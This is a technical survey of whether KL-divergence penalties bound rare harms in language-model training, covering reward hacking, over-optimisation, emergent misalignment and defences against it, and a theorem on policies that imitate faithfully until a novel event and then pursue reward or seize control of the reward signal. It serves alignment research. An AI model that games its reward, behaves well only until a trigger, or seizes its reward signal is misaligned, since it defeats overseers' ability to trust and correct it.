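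A training run that samples 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of producing a one-in-a-million harm, so it is unlikely to reinforce that harm directly, even if the reward favours it. But if changes elsewhere in the network make the harm more likely, the reward and the KL penalty will rarely correct the increase, because both are usually computed from the sampled responses.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the lack of correction in a toy experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. The outputs were short enough to calculate the exact probability of producing any word on a list consisting mostly of swear words. Standard methods cut that probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. A method that trained a second model to seek out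 low-reward outputs reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward. The average reward therefore didn't reflect a large difference in the rate of bad outputs. The experiment gave no sign of a drift towards harm, however, since the bad words earned low rewards and every method made them rarer.

Limited search may protect current models only temporarily. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that maximise a fixed but imperfect measure of outcomes. It gives conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe but highly capable optimisation tends to end in catastrophe. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, while a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward would do everything in its power to obtain it, whatever the effect on the world. The theory can't predict the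 outcome of a particular training run, because it assumes an agent that finds the true optimum of its objective, which no present run does. But it suggests that the claim that training will not find the bad policy depends partly on the optimisation being weak.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The ratio bound also assumes a bounded reward. Mroueh notes that most reward models are unbounded because their last layer can output any number. Kwa and colleagues examined what a KL penalty can achieve when the reward is unbounded. They model the training reward as the true utility of a response plus an error, and their results depend on how often the error is extreme.

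A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any average reward and any positive KL divergence, however small, some policy achieves that reward at that divergence. They construct the policy with the same reweighting that attains the bound for a single event. Here the event is a reward above a high threshold t, and the policy raises its probability to about c/t.

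Suppose that under the reference the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1, which makes the average reward 1.5. With c = 10 and a threshold of 1,000, the new policy exceeds the threshold in 1% of responses, compared with one in a billion under the reference. Its average reward is about 16.5 and its divergence is 0.15 nats. If we raise the threshold to a million, the policy exceeds it once in 100,000 responses. The average reward is still about 16.5, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. Each extreme response earns more reward as the threshold rises, so fewer of them produce the same average. The divergence falls because the frequency of these responses drops faster than the logarithm of their rarity under the reference grows.

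If the true utility has light tails, such a small divergence can barely change its average. The policy then earns an enormous reward while being no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" refers to the loss of all benefit from training rather than to a disaster, but the theorem can also apply to disasters. If the harm from responses is heavy-tailed under the reference, a policy at a tiny KL divergence can have arbitrarily high expected harm.

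Increasing the penalty does not help, because with a heavy-tailed reward Z is infinite for every β and the penalised objective has no maximum. The problem is not specific to KL. Kwa and colleagues also studied an optimiser that samples from the reference's outputs above a reward threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, heavy-tailed errors again cancelled all the benefit as the threshold rose.

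The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. If utility is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. This requires independence. In one counterexample, errors occur only on middling responses and average zero at every level of quality. Selecting for very high reward still yields middling responses, because a large error on one of those is more common than a truly excellent response. Even with independence, the theorem concerns average utility, which can improve while a rare harm becomes more frequent.

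Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts by Llama 2's 7B chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were light-tailed. When they searched for sequences with high rewards, the best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average.

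This is fair evidence that the two models don't have the tails the theorem requires. But a sample of 16,000 can't show the shape of the tail at one in a million, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of utility.

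They think the danger depends on how the developer uses KL. With a fixed penalty, the policies in the theorem are only one family among many that score well. They think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together during training, possibly along with real utility. They are more worried about a cap on the divergence, or an adaptive penalty that aims for a fixed value. Once the divergence can't grow, an optimiser can still raise the reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can keep the divergence within its limit by letting the quality of ordinary responses fall. This is awkward for safety because the bounds on q assume such a cap.

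Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail and so prevents this failure. It can introduce a different failure if the real stakes are heavy-tailed. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### When more reward makes the model worse

A milder failure, called over-optimisation, is well documented. In 2023 Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels, and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then peaked and declined, while the proxy reward kept rising. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

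Mroueh shows that no policy can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K) if the reward's tails under the reference are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under that condition, a better algorithm can't beat the square-root growth. The later decline comes from errors in the proxy. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these errors depend on utility, since independent light-tailed errors would not produce the decline.

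In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias extended this work to the amount of preference data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold reward closely, although ln M without the square root fitted about as well when the preferences were noisy. They used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of sampled responses, and left policy training to future work.

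Under their theory, the KL budget should grow with ln M, which is 12.6 for their largest dataset. A budget of 12.6 nats would allow the probability of a harmful output to rise from one in a million to 93%. A developer who picks the budget with the best average reward therefore gets almost no guarantee about rare harms.

The resulting model may still be far from this worst case, as best-of-n sampling shows. A harmful response can win only if it is among the n candidates, so its probability is at most n times p. With n = 8,192, the most that Aouad and colleagues used, the divergence can be as high as 8 nats. A budget of 8 nats allows a harm rate of 63%, but best-of-n can't exceed 0.8%, even if the proxy gives harmful responses its highest scores. This limit comes from how best-of-n selects outputs, and gradient-based training has no equivalent.

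Experiments on over-optimisation don't point to a KL budget that is safe for every model. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their reference models without immediately collapsing, but the 2.8-billion model over-optimised severely at a similar divergence. These runs rewarded varied output and had no KL penalty, so they test how far a model can diverge before it over-optimises. Runs with a well-tuned KL penalty were more stable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that KL penalties may help only near the initial policy. It reports that restricting the model to outputs covered by the reward model's data avoided over-optimisation at larger divergences.

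The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback also slows the decline, but with diminishing gains. All of this work measures average reward, so it can't show whether a one-in-a-million harm becomes more frequent before the average peaks, afterward, or not at all.

### A KL term as a defence in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on narrow data tests the developer's objection more directly. The GPT models trained on insecure code showed emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour to subjects outside the training data, even though fitting that data doesn't require this wider change. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a KL term can prevent it.

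The study fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, with 5,400 training examples from each. The defence added λ times the KL divergence from the original model to the training loss, computed on the same narrow data. The fine-tuned models then answered 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training field, and another language model judged the answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to these questions with λ = 0.1, and the share on held-out questions from the training field, which measures how well the model learned its narrow task.

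| Training data | General questions, no KL term | General questions, with KL | Training field, no KL term | Training field, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The KL term removed over 90% of the misalignment on general questions in all four cases, but did not bring the rate all the way down to the original model's 0.08%. Results were similar for a version with 32 billion parameters, where the term reduced the rate after legal training from 40.8% to 5.8%. These large effects occurred on prompts the penalty did not cover, which is evidence that a KL term on one kind of prompt can restrain a model on others.

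On the medical data, a penalty strength of λ = 0.01 left 15.4% of general answers misaligned, while λ = 0.3 left none. The stronger penalty also cut misaligned answers in the training field to 6.6%, meaning the model had barely learned the task.

The KL term's effect on harmless tasks varied more. Kaczér and colleagues tested arithmetic with redefined symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but adding the KL term kept it at 1% or below. The term did no damage on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where the score rose from 41.6% to 44.6%. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 90.7% without a KL penalty and 87.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1. A weight of 1 lowered accuracy to 61.3%, below the model's 66.3% before training.

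Another defence gave a better compromise. It mixed in 5% of extra examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them much lower probability than an aligned model does. This reduced misalignment on general questions to between 0.3% and 1.5%. The model still learned its narrow task fully, but it gave incoherent answers more often than with the KL term.

The misalignment scores come from single runs, and the score for the same legal setting is given as 2.2% in one place and 3.0% in another, though such differences are small compared with a fall from 25%. A more serious weakness is that the protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that misalignment spread again after a little training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues suggest that training produces the broad form of misalignment because it takes smaller changes to the network's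 parameters than the narrow form and is more stable.

That explanation weakens the developer's objection, because it means a harmful policy can be the easiest to reach even when the training data don't require one. The data may not even need to be harmful. Fine-tuning the 7B model on correct code raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.08% to 1.3%, though the other three harmless datasets had much smaller effects or none.

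All these harms are common enough to count in a sample of answers. The percentages for the 7B model move in steps of about 0.04 points, which suggests about 2,400 answers per model. Finding no misaligned answers among 2,400 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.12%, more than a thousand times one in a million.

The divergence that remained under the penalty is also large enough to allow rare harms. After medical training with λ = 0.1, the rate on general questions rose from 0.08% to 1.6%, which requires a divergence of at least 0.03 nats per answer on those questions. A divergence of that size would allow a separate one-in-a-million harm to reach a rate of about 0.4%, and a test with 24 questions would probably not include the prompts that trigger it.

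## References that are imperfect or replaced

The bounds so far compare the adapted model with its reference, and p is the reference's harm rate. But developers often value a reference as a stand-in for a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of the careful people whose writing it learned to imitate. The reference is usually a model fine-tuned on example answers, though according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

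A developer who has measured p on the reference can ignore the trusted policy, because the bounds don't involve it. For very rare harms, though, sampling may not determine how small p is, and reasoning from the training data is not a reliable substitute. An adapted model can cause the harm in a few per cent of its responses even if the people who wrote the training examples would never cause it, the reference imitates them closely, and the adapted model stays close to the reference.

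### Two small divergences and a large one

Cohen and colleagues use a single yes-or-no choice to prove that staying close to an imperfect reference does not bound a model's KL divergence from the trusted policy. The trusted policy never takes the harmful action, and the reference takes it with probability ε/2, where ε is at most 1. KL(trusted‖reference) is then −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. The adapted model copies the reference exactly, so KL(adapted‖reference) is zero. But KL(adapted‖trusted) is infinite, because the trusted policy gives zero probability to the harmful action that the adapted model sometimes takes.

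KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a model can be close to a reference that is close to a trusted policy without being close to the trusted policy itself. Here the problem comes from the order of the arguments. Training the reference to predict the trusted policy's actions reduces KL(trusted‖reference), and typically can guarantee a small value only in that order. A value of 0.01 nats allows the reference to cause harm in 1% of its responses, even if the trusted policy never would. An adapted model with KL(adapted‖reference) of 0.01 nats can then cause harm in 2.7% of its responses.

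The main worry is that the copy's divergence from the trusted policy can be finite and small even when the copy causes harm far more often. Suppose the trusted policy took the harmful action once in a billion times, and the reference and its copy took it in 0.5% of cases. The divergence would be only 0.07 nats, but the copy would take the harmful action five million times as often as the trusted policy.

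### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

More data should make a reference a better imitator, but the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that any amount of data would close the gap, even for an ideal learner.

The imitator considers every computer program that might be producing the trusted policy's actions. Each program's starting weight halves for every extra bit of length, so shorter programs start with more weight. After each observed action, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the action. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is a formal version of Occam's razor.

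Suppose an event that takes few bits to describe happens for the first time. For every program that predicts the trusted actions, there is a second program that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the reward. The second program needs extra code to recognise the event, compute the reward, and search for a plan that reaches a chosen level of reward. If that code takes Δ bits, the second program's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's.

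Data can't change this ratio before the event occurs, because the two programs have made the same predictions all along. When the event does occur, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. No likelihood ratio can exceed 2^Δ, so a model that switches to the reward-seeking policy has a divergence of at most Δ ln 2 nats from then on. (The printed theorem divides Δ by ln 2, which gives a looser bound than the proof does.)

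With Δ = 20 bits, the switch adds at most 13.9 nats of KL divergence, about the same as making a one-in-a-million event certain. The amount doesn't depend on how long the model goes on acting, because after a few reward-seeking actions the twins dominate the imitator's predictions and the imitator itself predicts more such actions. Until the event, the model can copy the imitator, which adds no divergence. The proof limits every likelihood ratio, so even a cap on the ratio for each output would permit the switch unless the cap were below 2^Δ.

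More training data helps only by covering more simple events, and some always remain unseen. For example, the arrival of time step 10¹⁰⁰ will be new, yet its description is short. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

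Replacing KL with total variation would make matters worse. Under a limit on total variation, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

### How far the theorem applies to trained networks

The theorem is worrying only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and if the optimiser is capable enough to find that behaviour. Cohen and colleagues state both assumptions. A total KL limit of 20 nats allows about 29 bits of extra code, which is too little to write a planning algorithm in an ordinary programming language. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a switch is possible within that limit, although it doesn't rule out other routes that need less divergence. If the code took 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, the divergence would be up to 693 nats.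 An agent with a cap of 0.001 nats per token could accumulate that much over 693,000 tokens, so the result matters mainly for long-running agents without a tight lifetime limit.

Solomonoff induction isn't computable, so no network performs it. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they favour short programs in a similar way. The first half of the problem surely carries over, since a language model trained on text minimises KL(data‖model) and so can give too much probability to things the writers would never do. It is much less clear that a network assigns probability specifically to pursuing reward after a new event.

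Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher tests only part of their theory. The agent exploited the base model's readiness to continue a simple pattern, but the pattern's simplicity did not come from its being rewarding, as it does for the theorem's policies. They also guess that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to a student in need in fewer than one in 22,000 real teaching conversations. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they infer that the 10-nat agents were more than 10 nats from the process that generated the training data. This is plausible but loose, because those agents were silent only some of the time. An agent that was silent in half its conversations could be as little as 4.3 nats from a process that produces such silence once in 22,000 conversations.

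### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy keeps the KL limit but changes the reference to a more cautious imitator, designed in the earlier paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its models of the trusted policy, so an action gets some probability if any plausible model allows it. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human demonstrator to choose.

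Suppose three equally weighted models give these probabilities for the next action.

| | Continue | Delete the files | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 5% | |
| Model 2 | 90% | 10% | |
| Model 3 | 100% | 0% | |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 95% | 5% | |
| Cautious imitator (lowest) | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The imitator ranks models by weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models in the plausible set, and the imitator asks for help more often. The true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9%.

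While the true policy is in the set, the lowest probability for any action can't exceed the true one, and lower reference probabilities can only increase the divergence. Therefore

KL(π‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π‖trusted policy),

and any budget that holds against the cautious imitator also holds against the trusted policy. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

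For a model that always acts, the single-event bound then applies with p equal to the trusted policy's harm rate. This fixes the reference but not the weakness of KL, so the guarantee is strong only for actions the trusted policy never takes.

Acting when the imitator might ask for help also uses up the KL budget. At any step where the imitator would ask with probability 10%, a model that always acts adds at least 0.105 nats, so ten such steps exceed a budget of 1 nat. If the plausible models disagree completely, the minimum probability they assign to each action is zero, and taking any action makes the KL divergence infinite. The adapted model must therefore also be able to stop and ask for help.

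The requests for help became manageable in a toy problem. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent's taste. A client would quit after seeing strong evidence that the choices followed the wrong pattern. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

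The proven guarantees are much weaker than this. The sum over all time steps of the cubed probability of asking is finite, but that still allows the imitator to keep asking forever. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. Another result directly bounds the probability that the imitator causes an event that the demonstrator rarely causes, but this bound depends on the event's rarity only through a power of its logarithm. With the toy problem's settings and equal starting weights, the bound is below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability for the event is below about e^(−6×10¹⁹).

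All these results assume that the demonstrator's exact policy is among the imitator's models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many realistic settings. The developer must also choose α without knowing w.

Cohen and colleagues had no practical version of the method to test in 2024, because it requires weights for an enormous class of models and a minimum over all the plausible ones. They suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate the plausible set, but hesitate to recommend it where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Networks trained on the same data may share an error. If the trusted policy never takes a particular harmful action, but every network gives that action a probability of one in 10,000, the minimum is also one in 10,000 and the guarantee fails.

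### When the latest model becomes the reference

Developers also deliberately replace a trusted reference during training with the latest version of the model. Many small updates can then take the model far from the tested version, as with a moving trust region.

Suppose a developer allows each update to move the model up to 0.01 nats from the current reference, then uses the updated model as the next reference. Starting from a harm rate of one in a million, we can apply the exact event bound repeatedly, using the largest q from one update as p for the next. The last column shows a looser rule for a frozen reference, under which the model's total divergence can reach the sum of all the limits so far.

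| Updates | Largest q, reference replaced each time | Largest q, frozen reference, summed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.99% | 0.29% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.41% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 0.53% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 0.64% |
| 6 | 13% | 0.76% |
| 7 | 18% | 0.87% |
| 8 | 24% | 0.98% |
| 9 | 30% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 36% | 1.2% |

If the model had to stay within 0.01 nats of the original reference, the limit would remain at 0.16% after any number of updates. Replacing the reference after each update lets the limit reach 100% at the 23rd. Once the first update has made the harm a thousand times as common, the second starts from a reference in which the harm is no longer very rare, so raising its rate further adds little KL divergence.

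After ten worst-case updates, the model is 4.4 nats from the original, 44 times the sum of the ten budgets. The training log would show only ten divergences of 0.01 nats. A cap on the likelihood ratio works much better because log ratios, unlike KL divergences, add across updates. If no update could raise any output's probability by more than a factor of e^0.01, ten updates could raise a harm rate by at most 10.5% in relative terms.

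The worst case requires every update to favour the same harm, which is unlikely if the updates have unrelated aims, but repeated training on one reward favours the same outputs each time. If every round finds the exact optimum of its penalised objective, the model after n rounds is the original reference with each output reweighted by exp(n r/β). Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive this form in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states the equivalent result that n rounds act like a single penalty of weight β/n. With rewards between 0 and 1, ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one at β = 0.1, and the limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million harm rises from 2.7 in a million after one round to 2.2% after ten.

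### What a frozen reference costs in learning

Developers replace a frozen reference because it hinders learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long reinforcement-learning runs for reasoning, the KL term increasingly dominates the loss, so the updates shrink. Its recipe periodically resets the reference to a recent snapshot of the model and restarts the optimiser's state. This lets the model keep improving while the penalty still stabilises training.

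Resetting the reference model has mixed results in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared resets with a tuned, fixed KL penalty on summaries of Reddit posts, judged by a separate reward model. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the comparison summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% without. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rates were 82.0% and 82.5%. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with resets, at 49.2% against 52.8%. Weakening a fixed penalty did not reproduce the Pythia model's gain, so the formula for exact optima is only a rough guide to real training.

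Huang and colleagues give a theoretical account of why a frozen reference can hold training back. They measure a model's coverage by the expected number of samples needed to find a best response. In a problem they constructed, the original model produces the best response at least one time in six. Basic policy-gradient training then steadily raises the average reward while the best response becomes exponentially rare, and learning stalls because the model rarely produces the response that training should reinforce. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the highest reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. This happens with exact gradients and with a KL penalty of any strength.

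The penalty fails here because KL(π‖π0) does little to preserve common outputs. Dropping a response that has probability one in six under π0 adds only 0.18 nats to the divergence. A stronger penalty would preserve such responses but also keep the model from approaching the highest reward.

With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round because the improvements accumulate. If each round comes close enough to its optimum, the model keeps at least half the original probability of a best response on most prompts. For the constructed problem, with a penalty weight of 1 and a target within 0.01 of the best reward, the theorem requires 249 rounds. Together they have the effect of a single penalty with a weight of about 0.004, which is far too weak to rule out any harm rate for a one-in-a-million event. The resets help the model learn because they let it move this far from its starting point.

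Each round must also end very close to its optimum, within about six billionths of a nat in the same example. This is partly because small errors accumulate, and partly because a KL limit keeps an event's probability from changing much only if the limit is small compared with that probability. The full guarantees, including the number of training steps, cover simplified models with fixed features, and the theory treats a response as a single unit instead of a sequence of tokens. The theory is a reason to expect that frozen references can be a significant disadvantage, but it doesn't measure the disadvantage for any language model.

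Prominent developers commonly replace the reference model during training. Huang and colleagues identify periodic resets in DeepSeek's training procedures, and find that Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2 recipes have the same effect through a loss that compares each new policy with the latest one. In such recipes, the reference in the KL term serves to stabilize learning, and its harm rate is unknown unless someone tests the new reference. A developer can still keep a copy of the originally tested model and compute the finished model's divergence from it, whatever reference the training used.

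## Measuring the divergence and the reference's harm rate

To use the bound on a single event, kl(q‖p) ≤ K, developers need values for K and p. They have to estimate K from samples unless they have a hard budget. They always have to estimate p, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible harmful responses.

### Estimating K

The simplest way to estimate K is to sample responses from the adapted model, compute each response's log-probability under both models, and average the differences. This estimator, called K1, is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the true divergence. A single estimate can still be far off and can even be negative, although a KL divergence can't be.

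The worst-case model with K = 1 and p = one in a million shows how this happens. Its harmful responses have a log ratio of 11.46, and its harmless ones −0.10. A sample of ten responses has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case the estimate is −0.10 nats.

A popular alternative, K3, adds a correction to each log ratio, equal to the reference's probability divided by the adapted model's, minus 1. The correction averages zero, so K3 is also unbiased, and K3 is never negative. On the same ten harmless responses, K3 gives 0.005 nats, which looks more believable than −0.10 but is about 200 times too low. A third estimator, half the squared log ratio, is biased, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026).

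A better estimator adds up the exact KL between the full next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) prove that this estimator is unbiased and never negative, and that its variance never exceeds that of K1. They compared it with the other estimators on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts. The table gives the results with one response per prompt.

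| Estimator | Average estimate (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| K3 | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Full next-token distributions | 6.76 | 0.11 |

K3 did worst because its correction becomes enormous when the adapted model produces a response that fine-tuning has made much rarer, such as a negative review. Amini and colleagues attribute K3's low average to numerical instability.

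According to *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), training systems often store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, typically 20 at most, and the combined probability of the remaining 100,000 or so. Merging tokens can lower the measured divergence but never raise it. Suppose the remaining tokens have a total probability of 1% under both models, but the probability of one harmful token among them has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand. The true divergence is about 0.006 nats, but the divergence calculated from the merged probabilities is zero. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) restores an unbiased estimate by computing the terms for the most likely tokens exactly and sampling from the rest, though a sample will rarely include the harmful token.

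K3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the model whose divergence it measures, according to the PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. On other text it still gives a plausible positive number, but that number estimates neither KL(π‖π0) nor KL(π0‖π).

Penalizing an unbiased estimate of K doesn't ensure that training reduces K. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how these estimators behave as penalties. If K1 is a term in the training loss, its average gradient is zero, so it doesn't systematically pull the model towards the reference. K3 in the loss, the usual arrangement in GRPO, does. But averaging the paper's formula shows that the gradient of K3 at each token is that of KL(π0‖π), the order with the much weaker guarantee for rare harms. Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient, and it also produced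 better models in the paper's experiments. A developer therefore can't infer K from the penalty in the training code and should measure it on the finished model.

### What the sample leaves out

A test set, like a training set, can miss the prompts on which the model has changed. If a change affects one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of including an affected one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. A better estimator can't make up for a test set that contains no affected prompts.

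Rare responses with very large log ratios cause a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues found a token sequence with a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2. If an adapted model produced it once in 100,000 responses, it would add 0.013 nats to K, and a sample of 20,000 responses would miss it 82% of the time. Because log ratios have no general ceiling, sampling alone can estimate K but can't give an upper limit on it. A developer who could prove such a ceiling would no longer need K, because the ceiling would already limit how much the rate of any harm could rise above the reference's.

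### Is a tiny K easier to verify than a low harm rate?

K must be at most 0.39p to guarantee that the rate of a harm has at most doubled. By a simple argument, verifying a K this small by sampling takes about as many responses as measuring q directly.

*Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) derives that the KL divergence between two nearby models is about half the variance of the log ratio. The standard error of K1 with n responses is therefore about √(2K/n), which falls to K only when n reaches 2/K. For p = one in a million and K = 0.39p, this is about five million responses. If the harm rate had doubled to two in a million, those responses would contain about ten harmful ones, so the developer could simply count them.

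The argument is sound for K1, but full next-token distributions can do better. Suppose the first token decides the outcome, and the probability of a harmful "yes" has risen from one in a million to two in a million. Computing the two distributions once shows the change without sampling a "yes". It also shows q, so the developer still gains little from K, except that K would reveal the change even if nobody knew which token was dangerous.

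Comparing next-token distributions saves fewer responses when the models differ only after an unusual beginning. Suppose one response in 100,000 begins by turning to a certain subject under either model, and these responses are harmful 10% of the time under the reference model and 20% under the other. The overall harm rate doubles from one to two in a million. The next-token distributions differ only after that beginning, so it takes about 300,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing any difference. That is fewer than counting harmful responses would take, but the number still depends on how rare the beginning is.

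Useful training also changes harmless responses, and those changes alone usually raise the divergence K far above one in a million. The bound is then too weak, even if K is measured perfectly.

### Three million trials for one in a million

The basic tool for bounding p is the rule of three. If each response is harmful with probability p, then n independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if all n responses are harmless, p is below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

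Supporting the claim that the harm rate p is below one in a million takes three million responses, all harmless. If one is harmful, about 4.7 million are needed. Estimating p takes more responses than showing that it is low. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) says that estimating the probability of a one-in-100,000 event takes around a million samples, which would produce about ten occurrences.

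The trials also have to resemble actual use, including the prompts and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. In one experiment in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the total probability of the harmful outputs that a search found from 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷.

More testing of the reference does little to improve the KL bound, because the bound depends on p only through its logarithm. With 3,000 harmless responses from the reference, p is below 0.1%, and a divergence of 0.01 nats limits q to 0.82%. With three million, the same divergence limits q to 0.16%.

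### Making rare harms common enough to count

Several methods estimate small probabilities with fewer samples by making the harm more frequent and then correcting for the change. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate small probabilities on transformers with one to four layers. They estimated how often each model would choose a particular next token on random inputs, where the true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

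Wu and Hilton's most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the event is common and weights each occurrence by its original probability divided by its new one. An occurrence that has become 10,000 times as likely therefore counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. They also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity, which was less accurate but doesn't require finding an input that triggers the event.

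In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful responses. They made a less safe variant of each model by adding a fixed vector, calculated from the difference between safe and unsafe examples, to the model's internal activations. To keep the variant close to the original, they blended the two models' next-token distributions or switched back to the original after a set number of tokens. A separate model judged whether each response was harmful.

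In tests on 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful response, which shows why small probabilities matter. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

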